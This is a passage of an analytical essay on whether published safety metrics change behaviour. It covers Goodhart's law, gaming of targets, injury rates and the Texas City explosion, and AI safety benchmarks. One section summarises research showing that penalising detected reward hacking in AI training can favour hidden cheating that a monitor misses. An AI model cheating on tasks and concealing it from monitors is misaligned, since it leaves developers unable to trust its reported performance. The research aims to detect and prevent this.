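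Employers had little reason to fear the enforcement agency. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same documents.

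Meyer and Rowan's theory fits the employers poorly. It explains why organisations adopt an accepted form without meaning it, but most of these employers did not adopt the form at all, and nobody seems to have punished them for leaving it out. Fear of lawsuits and a loose definition explain their silence better than a search for approval does. The theory fits the enforcement agency much better. Agency staff accepted documents more or less at face value, as Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to do, and did not use the agency's own workbook for assessing violations. The regulation may therefore have been as much a ceremony as the metric was.

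The case also can't show whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether hiring bias has gone up or down, because there are so few audits and no way to tell who should have published one.

### How ceremony can become practice

A policy adopted for show can later change behaviour, although the ceremony view is often taken to rule this out. *From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting method under outside pressure. Its established officials disliked the method and kept allocating money by their own judgement. But keeping up appearances took work, and the agency brought in people with the right training to do it. These newcomers believed in the method, and as they became more numerous and more senior, the agency began to allocate money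 as it had long claimed to.

Organisations that publish safety metrics for show could also end up acting on them, because someone has to produce the numbers. An analyst hired to fill in a report may start asking why the figures are bad, and may eventually run the department. However, Tilcsik studied only one agency, where the change depended on newcomers who believed in the practice and were promoted. A company that pays consultants to write its safety report does not gain such employees.

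A ceremonial practice that starts to change what an organisation does will not necessarily improve the results. The agency's new budgets may or may not have been better than the old ones, which is the gap between means and ends that worries Bromley and Powell. Local Law 144 produced a small example. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York in order to comply, though it used the software elsewhere. The law had changed what this employer did, even though the employer published no metric. Whether New York applicants gained depends on whether the people who replaced the software were less biased, and nobody has to audit those people.

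Metrics are also harder to keep ceremonial once outsiders publish the results or enforce the rules. Wisconsin's hospitals could not keep their results vague after employers published them. New York may now provide another test. The enforcement agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools themselves. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency also had a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, a step many could safely skip when nobody was checking.

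## The view that metrics change behaviour, but towards the number

People who hold this view think published metrics strongly influence behaviour, and that much of this influence is harmful. They accept that managers act when a bad number puts them at risk, but argue that these managers need a better number, and that there are usually easier ways to get one than making the hospital or factory safer. Publication then shifts people's effort towards whatever the metric counts.

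### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Around 1970 the Bank of England had one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, study whether the amount of money people held followed predictably from incomes and interest rates. It seemed to, and the Bank used the result to argue for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. After the limits were lifted in 1971, the quantity of money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, so the relationship had broken down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it. In the memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), Goodhart blames much of this on the rule change itself, which encouraged banks to compete hard for deposits.

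Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries in those years. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst breakdown almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship broke down for the Bank's chosen broad measure but held for a narrower one. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a mock law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a reference entry reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he later called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

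The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) at a conference in Hungary in 1974. In it, he proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it monitors.

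Police work illustrates both laws. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers could corrupt the number by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also raise it in a way that corrupted justice, by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to unsolved burglaries, including ones the burglar had not committed. In another of Campbell's cases, contractors in Texarkana who were to be paid for each pupil's improvement on a test taught pupils the answers to specific questions on it. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

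The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording, writing about British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

People quote all three statements as Goodhart's law, but the statements make different claims. Goodhart's is about prediction, Campbell's adds that the work itself is damaged, and Strathern's omits Goodhart's "tend to". Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally, since a target can remain a usable measure when cheating is difficult. A measure can also become less useful while the outcome improves. If every student studied harder and earned an upper second, the degree would distinguish them less well although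 they had all learned more. Showing that a metric has lost its value as a measure is therefore not enough to show that publishing it was a mistake.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that the slogan runs together:

- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the errors in it. A basketball team that picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets tall players who are not the best available.
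- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A wind gauge may be accurate in a breeze and read too low in a gale beyond its design limit.
- *Causal*: someone changes the measure without touching whatever used to link it to the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In colonial India, the story goes, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

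Only adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. Regressional failure happens even if everyone is honest, and no choice of metric avoids it entirely. Suppose half the variation between factories' injury rates in a given year is luck. A factory whose rate is four points better than average would then typically be about two points better with luck removed. A customer who picks the factory with the best rate will probably see a worse rate the following year, but will still probably do better than one who picked at random.

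El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two things that can happen when people push a metric very hard. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing further does nothing for the real goal, and in the strong form it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is very large. Roughly, if huge gaps are common enough, the very highest scores come mainly from cases where the metric is badly wrong. A customer who only wants a decent factory can therefore rely on an imperfect rating more safely than one who insists on the highest-rated factory in the world.

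### How managers game targets

Gwyn Bevan, whose work with Richard Hamblin makes up much of the case for the reputation pathway, also co-wrote one of the best accounts of gaming. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the English health service's targets with Soviet planning, where managers had 60 years to learn how to game targets. They use "gaming" a little more broadly than usual, to include letting performance slip where no target applies, and describe three forms.

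*Ratchet effects* arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result, which leads managers to hold back. A wise Soviet factory director, for example, beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. *Threshold effects* arise when everyone faces the same cutoff. A hospital that treats patients in three months has no reason to keep doing so if the target is six, and can let its waiting times rise. *Output distortion* means meeting the target at the expense of things nobody measures, as Soviet factories did when they met their quotas with shoddy goods. British family doctors' target to see patients within 48 hours seems to be another example. It led many practices to stop patients from booking further ahead, as a voter complained to Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign.

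Ratchet and threshold effects are hard to fix together. Under a common standard, good hospitals can let their performance fall until they only just meet it. Basing each hospital's target on its own past results prevents this, but gives hospitals a reason to hold back now, because better results would raise their future targets.

The amount of gaming should depend on what the managers are like. Bevan and Hood describe "saints", who report their own failures, and "honest triers", who don't volunteer bad news but don't fiddle the figures either. "Reactive gamers" share the system's goals but will game it if they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Targets work tolerably well as long as saints and honest triers remain the majority. But honest managers may start gaming if they are punished for reporting honestly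 while a neighbour is praised for fiddled figures. Some English ambulance services altered their recorded response times under this regime.

Goodhart points out that the authorities who set a target also like to announce success, and may choose not to act when they see others manipulating the result. The regulator and the regulated therefore share an interest in a good number.

### Ten hours of work

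A sensible-looking metric can misdirect effort. In an invented example, a team has ten hours a week for safety. An hour of real work, such as repairing a faulty valve, adds one point to safety and one to the team's published score. An hour of cosmetic work, such as rewriting old inspection reports to tick more boxes, adds nothing to safety and two points to the score.

If the team spends all ten hours on real work, safety rises by 10 and the score is 10. Each hour moved to cosmetic work raises the score by one and lowers the safety gain by one, so a team that does only cosmetic work scores 20 and does not improve safety. Among teams that differ only in how they split their hours, the highest scorers therefore improve safety the least. Before anyone cared about the score, teams would have had no reason to do cosmetic work, so a higher score would have meant more repairs and the score would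 have been a good guide to safety.

Now an auditor catches each cosmetic hour with probability *p* and cancels its points. The auditor might also impose a two-point fine for each one caught.

| One hour of | Safety | Score, no audit | Expected score, audit | Expected score, audit and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosmetic work | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2*p* | 2 − 4*p* |

With no fine, real work earns more points on average than cosmetic work when 1 is greater than 2 − 2*p*, or when *p* is above 0.5. With the fine, it earns more when *p* is above 0.25. A larger fine lowers this threshold further. With a fine of eight points, the auditor would need to catch only a little over one cosmetic hour in ten.

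The change at the threshold is abrupt. If the auditor catches 45% of cosmetic hours and there is no fine, the team still does only cosmetic work. Its expected score falls from 20 to 11, close to the 10 an honest team would get. An audit that is slightly too weak therefore makes the published number more believable without improving safety.

The example assumes a team that cares only about its score, which is unfair to most people who work in safety. A team that values a point of safety more than a point of score will do the real work even without an audit. The example also assumes that the auditor never mistakes real work for cosmetic work. A fine that often fell on honest teams would be much harder to defend. The calculation still suggests looking for trouble wherever cosmetic work raises the score more per hour than real work and nobody is likely to check. A company that ranked its programmers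 by how much AI-generated text they used would meet both conditions.

### When equivalent harms get different scores

Under Britain's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators increasingly treat metrics of users' exposure to harmful content as evidence that online platforms are complying. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked when a platform could improve such a metric without reducing harm.

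In Burnat and Davidson's model, a detector scores each item from 0 to 1 for how harmful it appears. The platform's metric is the average score of the items it recommends, weighted by how often it recommends each one, and the platform passes if the average stays below a limit. But the same video can appear with a different caption or thumbnail, and the same hateful post in different words. They prove that if two equivalent versions of a piece of harmful content get different scores, the platform can improve its metric by showing the lower-scoring version, without reducing the harm users see.

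The proof is only a few lines long, and the result is close to obvious once stated, but the size of the possible gap between measured and actual harm is less obvious. In one invented catalogue, a harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 when altered. With a limit of 0.20, the platform can recommend only the altered version and pass comfortably, although everything it shows is harmful.

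Burnat and Davidson's repair, the "semantic envelope", gives every version of an item the highest score that any equivalent version received. The altered item then also scores 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by swapping versions. They prove that this is the smallest change that treats equivalent versions alike and never lowers a score. The repair also caps the share of harmful content. If every harmful group of items has an envelope score of at least 0.85, a platform that passes with an average of 0.20 can be showing at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%, harmful content. When they simulated a platform that chose whatever maximised its own benefit, harmful content made up 7.4% of recommendations under the repaired metric and 100% under the original.

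The repair has serious limits, most of which Burnat and Davidson acknowledge:

- The detector has to recognise at least one version of each harmful item. If every version of some item scores 0.05 or less, the ceiling becomes at least 0.20 / 0.05, or 400%, and guarantees nothing.
- Someone has to decide which versions are equivalent and which groups are harmful. A low average error rate is not enough, because the platform can concentrate on exactly the items that the auditors got wrong. If each version in a group with a score of 0.90 has up to an 18% chance of a wrong label, the ceiling on expected harm rises from 22% to 40%.
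- The guarantee does not cover new kinds of alteration that the published rules fail to anticipate, or lobbying by platforms over the rules themselves.
- All the tests used synthetic scores. They show that a platform could game such a metric, not that any platform does.

The theorem concerns online content, but the same weakness also occurs elsewhere. In the invented factory, the nurse could remove a cut from the injury rate by calling it first aid. The equivalent fix would be to count every cut as an injury, whatever the nurse calls it. That would stop the relabelling but make the injury rate higher and cruder, and injuries to workers who never visit the nurse would still go uncounted.

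### Penalties that favour hidden failures

Audits and fines may teach people to hide gaming. Suppose an hour of cosmetic work earns the team 2 points and an hour of real work earns 1. The team can also disguise cosmetic work so well that the auditor never catches it, but the extra effort reduces the value of the hour to 1.5 points. Without an audit, the team has no reason to disguise anything. If the auditor starts to catch 60% of undisguised cosmetic hours, those hours fall to 0.8 points on average. That would make real work the best choice if the team couldn't disguise cosmetic work, but because it can, it switches to disguised hours. The auditor finds nothing and concludes that the team has reformed. A larger fine doesn't help, since it falls only on work that the auditor catches.

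Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, made a similar argument about AI training. Developers train models partly by rewarding success at tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward by cheating. A developer can respond by penalising any cheating that a monitor detects. Hochberg, who works on evolution, compares this to natural selection. The penalty removes the cheating that the monitor detects, but any it misses is still rewarded and may spread.

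In Hochberg's mathematical model, a penalty can restore honest work on tasks that the AI system is confident it can do. On tasks it is less sure of, the penalty favours hidden cheating if hiding reduces the system's reward by less than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating still brings more reward than honest work. When a task is impossible and cheating takes little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment.

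Hochberg suggests two alternatives. The developer can remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the flawed test that allowed it. In the ten-hour example, that means changing the score so that cosmetic work earns no points, which leaves no reason for disguise. The developer can also reward a model for honestly reporting that it cannot do a task, as long as someone checks a sample of those reports. Hospitals have a similar choice about whether to report their failures. St George's, a London hospital group that Bevan and Hood count among the "saints", twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work. If regulators punished only the failures they heard about, St George's would have had a reason to keep quiet.

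Nobody has yet tested Hochberg's conditions on real AI training. The argument also doesn't imply that penalties usually backfire. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs and found that models that passed the tests they could see but failed additional ones were less common where the penalties were stronger. But the argument does imply that a drop in detected misbehaviour isn't enough to show that a model has improved. To tell improvement from concealment, the developer would need a second monitor that played no part in training and is better at catching hidden cheating.

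### Gaming as evidence of influence

Gaming makes a metric less reliable, but it is also evidence against the view that metrics are mostly for show. Cosmetic work takes time, and falsifying a record can end a career. People don't usually spend that time or take that risk to improve a number that has no consequences for them.

Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the city's vote counts but trusted the census, even though officials took elaborate precautions against election fraud and few precautions over the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had constantly tried to corrupt the counts. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

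A defender of the ceremony view could reply that approval is also a reward, and that a company might make its injury rate look better to please customers while its managers ignored the figure. That is possible, but it concedes a lot, because in Meyer and Rowan's theory having the accepted forms is enough to win approval. A company that turns a rate of 6 into 4.5 must believe that somebody will treat the two numbers differently.

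Gaming shows that a number matters to somebody, but not to whom. The Texarkana contractors taught the test because their pay depended on the scores, which isn't evidence of whether the schools used those scores to improve their teaching. A lack of gaming isn't reassuring by itself either, because people may leave a number alone only because nothing depends on it, as with Chicago's census.

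## Whether workplace injury rates track the danger

Managers who work to improve a published number make people safer only if that number rises and falls with the danger. Workplace safety has the longest record for checking whether it does, because American employers have judged themselves and one another by the same injury rate for about fifty years.

The *total recordable incident rate* is the number of recordable injuries, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked:

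rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

An injury or illness is recordable if work caused it and it needed more than first aid, made the worker lose consciousness, or led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The injury rate is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers injured or made ill in a year. Clients use it to choose contractors, boards use it to judge managers, and it can affect a firm's insurance premiums.

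### How much of the rate is luck

Suppose a building contractor has three recordable injuries in 500,000 hours, about a year's work for 250 people. Its rate is 3 × 200,000 / 500,000, or 1.2 injuries per 200,000 hours. With the same site and the same habits, it could easily have had one recordable injury that year, or six, because whether a fall causes a bruise or a broken wrist depends partly on luck.

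If injuries happen independently at a steady average pace, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each count. A contractor with a true rate of 0.25 would have three or more injuries in only about one year in forty, and one with a true rate of 3.5 would have three or fewer about as rarely. The 95% range for the reported 1.2 therefore runs from about 0.25 to 3.5, so the site could be nearly three times as dangerous as the reported rate suggests, or much safer.

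This makes most comparisons between firms meaningless. Suppose a rival has six injuries in the same number of hours, for a rate of 2.4. A client would probably hire the first contractor. But if two equally dangerous firms had nine injuries between them, chance alone would split them six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time. Comparing a firm with its own past is not much easier. When the invented factory went from 24 injuries to 18, the owner really had fitted guards, but the figures alone could not have shown that the guards worked. More than 40% of the time, two equally dangerous years with 42 injuries between them would differ by six or more.

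Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* that a firm needs about 300 million hours of work to estimate a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.0 to within 0.05. That is a year's work for 150,000 people, yet firms with a few hundred workers often report the rate to two decimal places.

They also examined real records from ten construction firms, which covered monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. (The summary of an earlier version, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), gives 17 years, but its description of the method also gives 15.) For each firm, they fitted several statistical models to the injury rates, kept the best one, and repeatedly tested it on data they had held back. The best models predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4% of trials, so the researchers called the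 rate "96% to 98% random". They needed at least 100 months of data before a firm's past rate was a reasonable guide to its future rate.

"Random" here means that changes in a firm's injury rate are mostly noise. Even a firm whose danger never changed would have a rate that looked almost entirely random, because luck would cause all the movement. The result doesn't mean that all firms are equally dangerous or that injuries have no causes. The finding about 100 months suggests that firms do differ, but that it takes more than eight years to see it, by which time a firm may have changed its managers, its methods and its line of work.

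### Whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths

Many safety managers have assumed that minor injuries and deaths occur in fixed ratios and share the same causes, an idea that goes back to Herbert Heinrich's "safety pyramid". If so, a company that prevents cuts and sprains will also prevent deaths. Hallowell and colleagues found no visible link between recordable injury rates and deaths at the firms they studied, and concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons.

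This result is weaker than its headline figure suggests. The study reports 3.26 trillion hours of data, which can't be right. To accumulate that many hours in 15 years, ten firms would have needed about 109 million full-time workers, or roughly two-thirds of everyone employed in the United States. If the true figure was 3.26 billion, the firms had about 109,000 workers between them, which is plausible. At the American construction industry's usual death rate of about ten a year per 100,000 workers, they would have had around 160 deaths spread over 1,800 monthly records. Most records would contain no deaths, so even a real link could be hard to detect.

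There is other evidence that injury rates don't always track danger. Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks*, cite industry figures in which recordable injury rates fell over ten years while death rates levelled off. It seems safest not to assume that a falling injury rate means a falling risk of death. Measures that use frequent small failures to assess the risk of rare large ones, including some AI safety scores, need separate evidence that the two share causes.

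Companies still publish the recordable rate. The 2024 study examined 40 company sustainability reports from 2021, and 80% included it. About 90% said the company valued safety culture, but only 15% mentioned measuring what employees thought of safety at work. Only three companies gave figures for preventive activity, such as training. The researchers chose the reports for convenience, mostly from large construction and energy firms, so the percentages may not hold for other companies.

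Companies still publish the injury rate for understandable reasons. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that it is objective, easy to explain, and defined the same way across industries. All three major reporting standards they reviewed recommend it. A company that stopped publishing it might also seem to be hiding something.

### Whether very large samples rescue the rate

Defenders of the rate can reply that luck averages out over a large enough workforce. Even Hallowell and colleagues accept that the rate may be useful for comparing whole industries over long periods. An industry with a million full-time workers and a rate of 2.5 injuries per 100 workers has 25,000 injuries a year. The 95% range for that rate is about 2.47 to 2.53, so a fall to 2.3 would be far too large to put down to chance.

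But a larger sample removes only the effect of luck. The rate still leaves out unreported injuries and dangers that it doesn't measure. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. When OSHA looked into the petrochemical industry's record, it found a lower injury rate than in the rest of manufacturing. That comparison covered a whole industry and was probably accurate for ordinary injuries, but it was no guide to which industry was more likely to have a disaster that large.

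OSHA said in 1990 that it would start to consider the risk of catastrophe when deciding where to inspect. Yet between 1995 and March 2005, its federal inspectors made no planned comprehensive inspections of oil refineries under the rules meant to prevent such disasters, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed this partly on OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates.

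### The explosion at Texas City

The board was investigating an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled, and a backup alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, the relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

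Before the explosion, the refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. BP had worked to lower it, and in 2004 the site gave nearly all its employees new training in safe behaviour and logged 48,000 observations of people at work. That July, managers told a visiting senior executive that the injury rate was the "best ever". The rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, where safety counted for 10% of the bonus and cost-related measures for 50%.

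*Process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, was meanwhile getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 a year to 607. A fire in March 2004 caused $30 million of damage. Three workers died on the site that year, two of them burned by hot water and steam. The deaths hardly affected the injury rate, because OSHA's formula leaves deaths out and BP's version counted each as one more injury. Eight days before the explosion, the site's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

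BP's executives had many of these warnings. One of them told investigators that the leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is a clear case of a metric influencing a decision. It also fits means-ends decoupling well, since the training and observations took place but had little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower.

On the board's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five, although BP managed personal safety relatively well. The panel wrote that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted in Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*), and that other companies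 had used injury rates this way too.

The injury rate was only part of the problem. The Chemical Safety Board also found that years of budget cuts had damaged maintenance and training. After the deaths of 2004, BP ordered another 25% cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager negotiated back less than half of it. Executives who wanted to save money had a reason to prefer the reassuring number to the alarming reports. A better metric might have made the cuts harder to defend, but it might not have stopped them. Much of the pressure also came from internal bonuses, so the case is better evidence of what the rate fails to measure than of the effects of publishing it.

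### When pay or contracts depend on the rate

The rate becomes less trustworthy still when people lose money by reporting injuries honestly. Because the counts are small, hiding a single injury can matter as much as a large improvement in safety. Suppose a client hires only contractors with a rate below 1.0. The contractor with 500,000 hours then needs to report no more than two injuries a year. If its true average is three, the Poisson distribution gives these odds:

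| What the contractor does | Chance of qualifying |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing and reports honestly | 42% |
| Makes the site a third safer and reports honestly | 68% |
| Changes nothing and hides one injury | 65% |

Making a building site a third safer is expensive and slow, but a supervisor may be able to hide an injury just by persuading someone to record a cut as first aid. The client's rule also rejects about a third of the contractors who made the improvement and accepts more than two-fifths of those who did nothing. Bonuses tied to the injury rate work in much the same way. Hallowell and colleagues warn that a company which judges managers by the rate is probably rewarding "nothing more than random variation".

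Some evidence suggests that people at Texas City kept bad news to themselves. The site's March 2005 safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" among its main risks. After the 2004 fire, BP's investigators wrote that the incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". The Baker panel concluded that BP's process-safety system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses at its American refineries.

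None of these sources counts unreported injuries, so they can't show how far the refinery's true injury rate was from the published one. Workers also had reasons other than bonuses not to report injuries. Many said in a consultant's survey that they felt blamed when they got hurt, so the effect of bonuses at Texas City can't be separated from the effect of fear.

### Counting leaks instead of injuries

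Both investigations recommended that refineries measure process safety directly, with two kinds of indicator. *Lagging indicators* count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks. *Leading indicators* track whether people are doing the work that prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time. The Chemical Safety Board asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, to write a standard that included indicators for nationwide public reporting.

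The institute published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It has four tiers:

1. The most serious releases of dangerous material, such as those that cause a death or a major fire.
2. Releases with smaller consequences.
3. Near misses, such as a process that exceeds its safe limits or a demand on a safety device.
4. The upkeep of safeguards, such as whether staff complete inspections and repairs on time.

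The first two tiers are for public reporting, and the other two are mainly for a plant's own use.

Leaks have two advantages over injuries as a guide to explosions. They can lead to them, and at a troubled site they can be common enough to reveal a trend. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 399 leaks to 607 in two years, although better reporting could explain some of it. But serious releases are rare at any one plant, so chance can distort the first-tier count, just as it can distort the injury rate.

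The fourth tier avoids that problem, because a refinery carries out thousands of inspections and repairs. At Texas City, the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the fall came after this measure was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003. If the manager was right, the bonus had affected what people did. It may not have affected how well they did it, though, because the board also found that people at the refinery habitually ticked off safety steps that nobody had carried out.

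Ordinary building sites have few chemical leaks to count. Hallowell and colleagues suggest that inspectors could instead record the share of life-threatening hazards on a site that have a direct safeguard. This measure focuses much more closely on what kills people than a count of minor injuries such as cut fingers, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet studied whether it predicts injuries.

The third tier would probably have given the best warning of the Texas City explosion. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of its gauge. The refinery's computers recorded this, but operators did not report it and managers did not look at the records. Flammable material had also escaped from the same stack eight times, and three of those releases were not in any BP database. If companies had to publish near misses like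 these, outsiders would learn a great deal, but operators and managers would have another reason not to write them down.

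## Whether AI safety scores track the danger

Most AI safety scores record how a model answered a set of test questions. Few researchers have checked whether models with better scores do less harm in use, whereas they can compare a factory's injury rate with its deaths and explosions. A published score can mislead because the test measures something other than danger, the developer chose which result to publish, or the model tested is not the one people use.

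### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model that knows more repeats fewer falsehoods, so its score on a truthfulness test may rise even if its developer did no new safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this was among the safety benchmarks of the time.

They started with 26 openly available chat models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and 12 tests of general ability, which covered things like school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the spread was the same on every test. They then combined the 12 results into one number for each model:

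capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, sets the weights to spread the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible while keeping the weights' overall size fixed. These totals captured 71% of the variation across all 12 tests, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

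Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

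| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer, as judged by an AI model | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
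| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. A developer could improve its score on any of these just by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

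It was hard to tell which benchmarks had this problem without measuring. ANLI is a set of reasoning questions written to fool older models. Researchers class both it and jailbreak tests as "adversarial robustness", and give similar arguments for studying them. Yet ANLI scores had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while jailbreak scores had negative correlations.

Even the choice of formula can affect what a score measures. A model is *well calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 50% confidence and is right half the time, while another always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and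 the second 0.09, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and Brier scores, but only 0.20 between accuracy and an alternative that measures calibration alone.

Developers used benchmarks that correlate with capability to support safety claims. BBQ, a test for social bias, has one set of questions that can't be answered from the information given and another set that can. The second set mostly tests reading comprehension, and BBQ's designers included it as a contrast. Scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind was among the developers that reported them as a safety metric. This may have been a mistake rather than an attempt to mislead.

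A safety score that rises with general ability can still be accurate, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect. But the WMDP results suggest that the same growth in ability also gave models more knowledge useful for weapons. A developer could therefore publish an accurate, improving truthfulness score while its model became more dangerous overall.

### Whether the correlations belong to the tests or the models

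*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study. A commenter, shash42, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so a safety score could rise with capability because the safety work succeeded. The commenter added that the correlation for WMDP would turn positive if future developers removed knowledge about weapons from their best models. Someone could also change a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

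I think the objection is right about what a correlation can prove, and the study's own figures support it.

Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Both were tested on the same benchmark, so the difference presumably came from the training.

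In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations reflect the chosen models and might not hold for later ones, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding which safety problems persist as models improve. He suggested comparing only models trained with similar techniques, which would address much of the objection.

adamk also acknowledged that a benchmark on which all models score about the same is less open to safetywashing than its correlation with capability suggests. Suppose the weakest model gets 70% on a safety test, the strongest gets 72%, and the ones in between line up perfectly by capability. The correlation is 1, but greater capability adds only two points. If a new safety technique then raises the score to 85%, capability can't explain most of the gain. He warned, though, that scores can be bunched together for reasons unrelated to a test's quality. On one test of moral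 choices, for instance, most models scored close to 100%.

The models in the study are long out of date, so its correlations shouldn't be applied to current models. Its method is still useful, and so is its main recommendation that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should also publish the benchmark's correlation with capability.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

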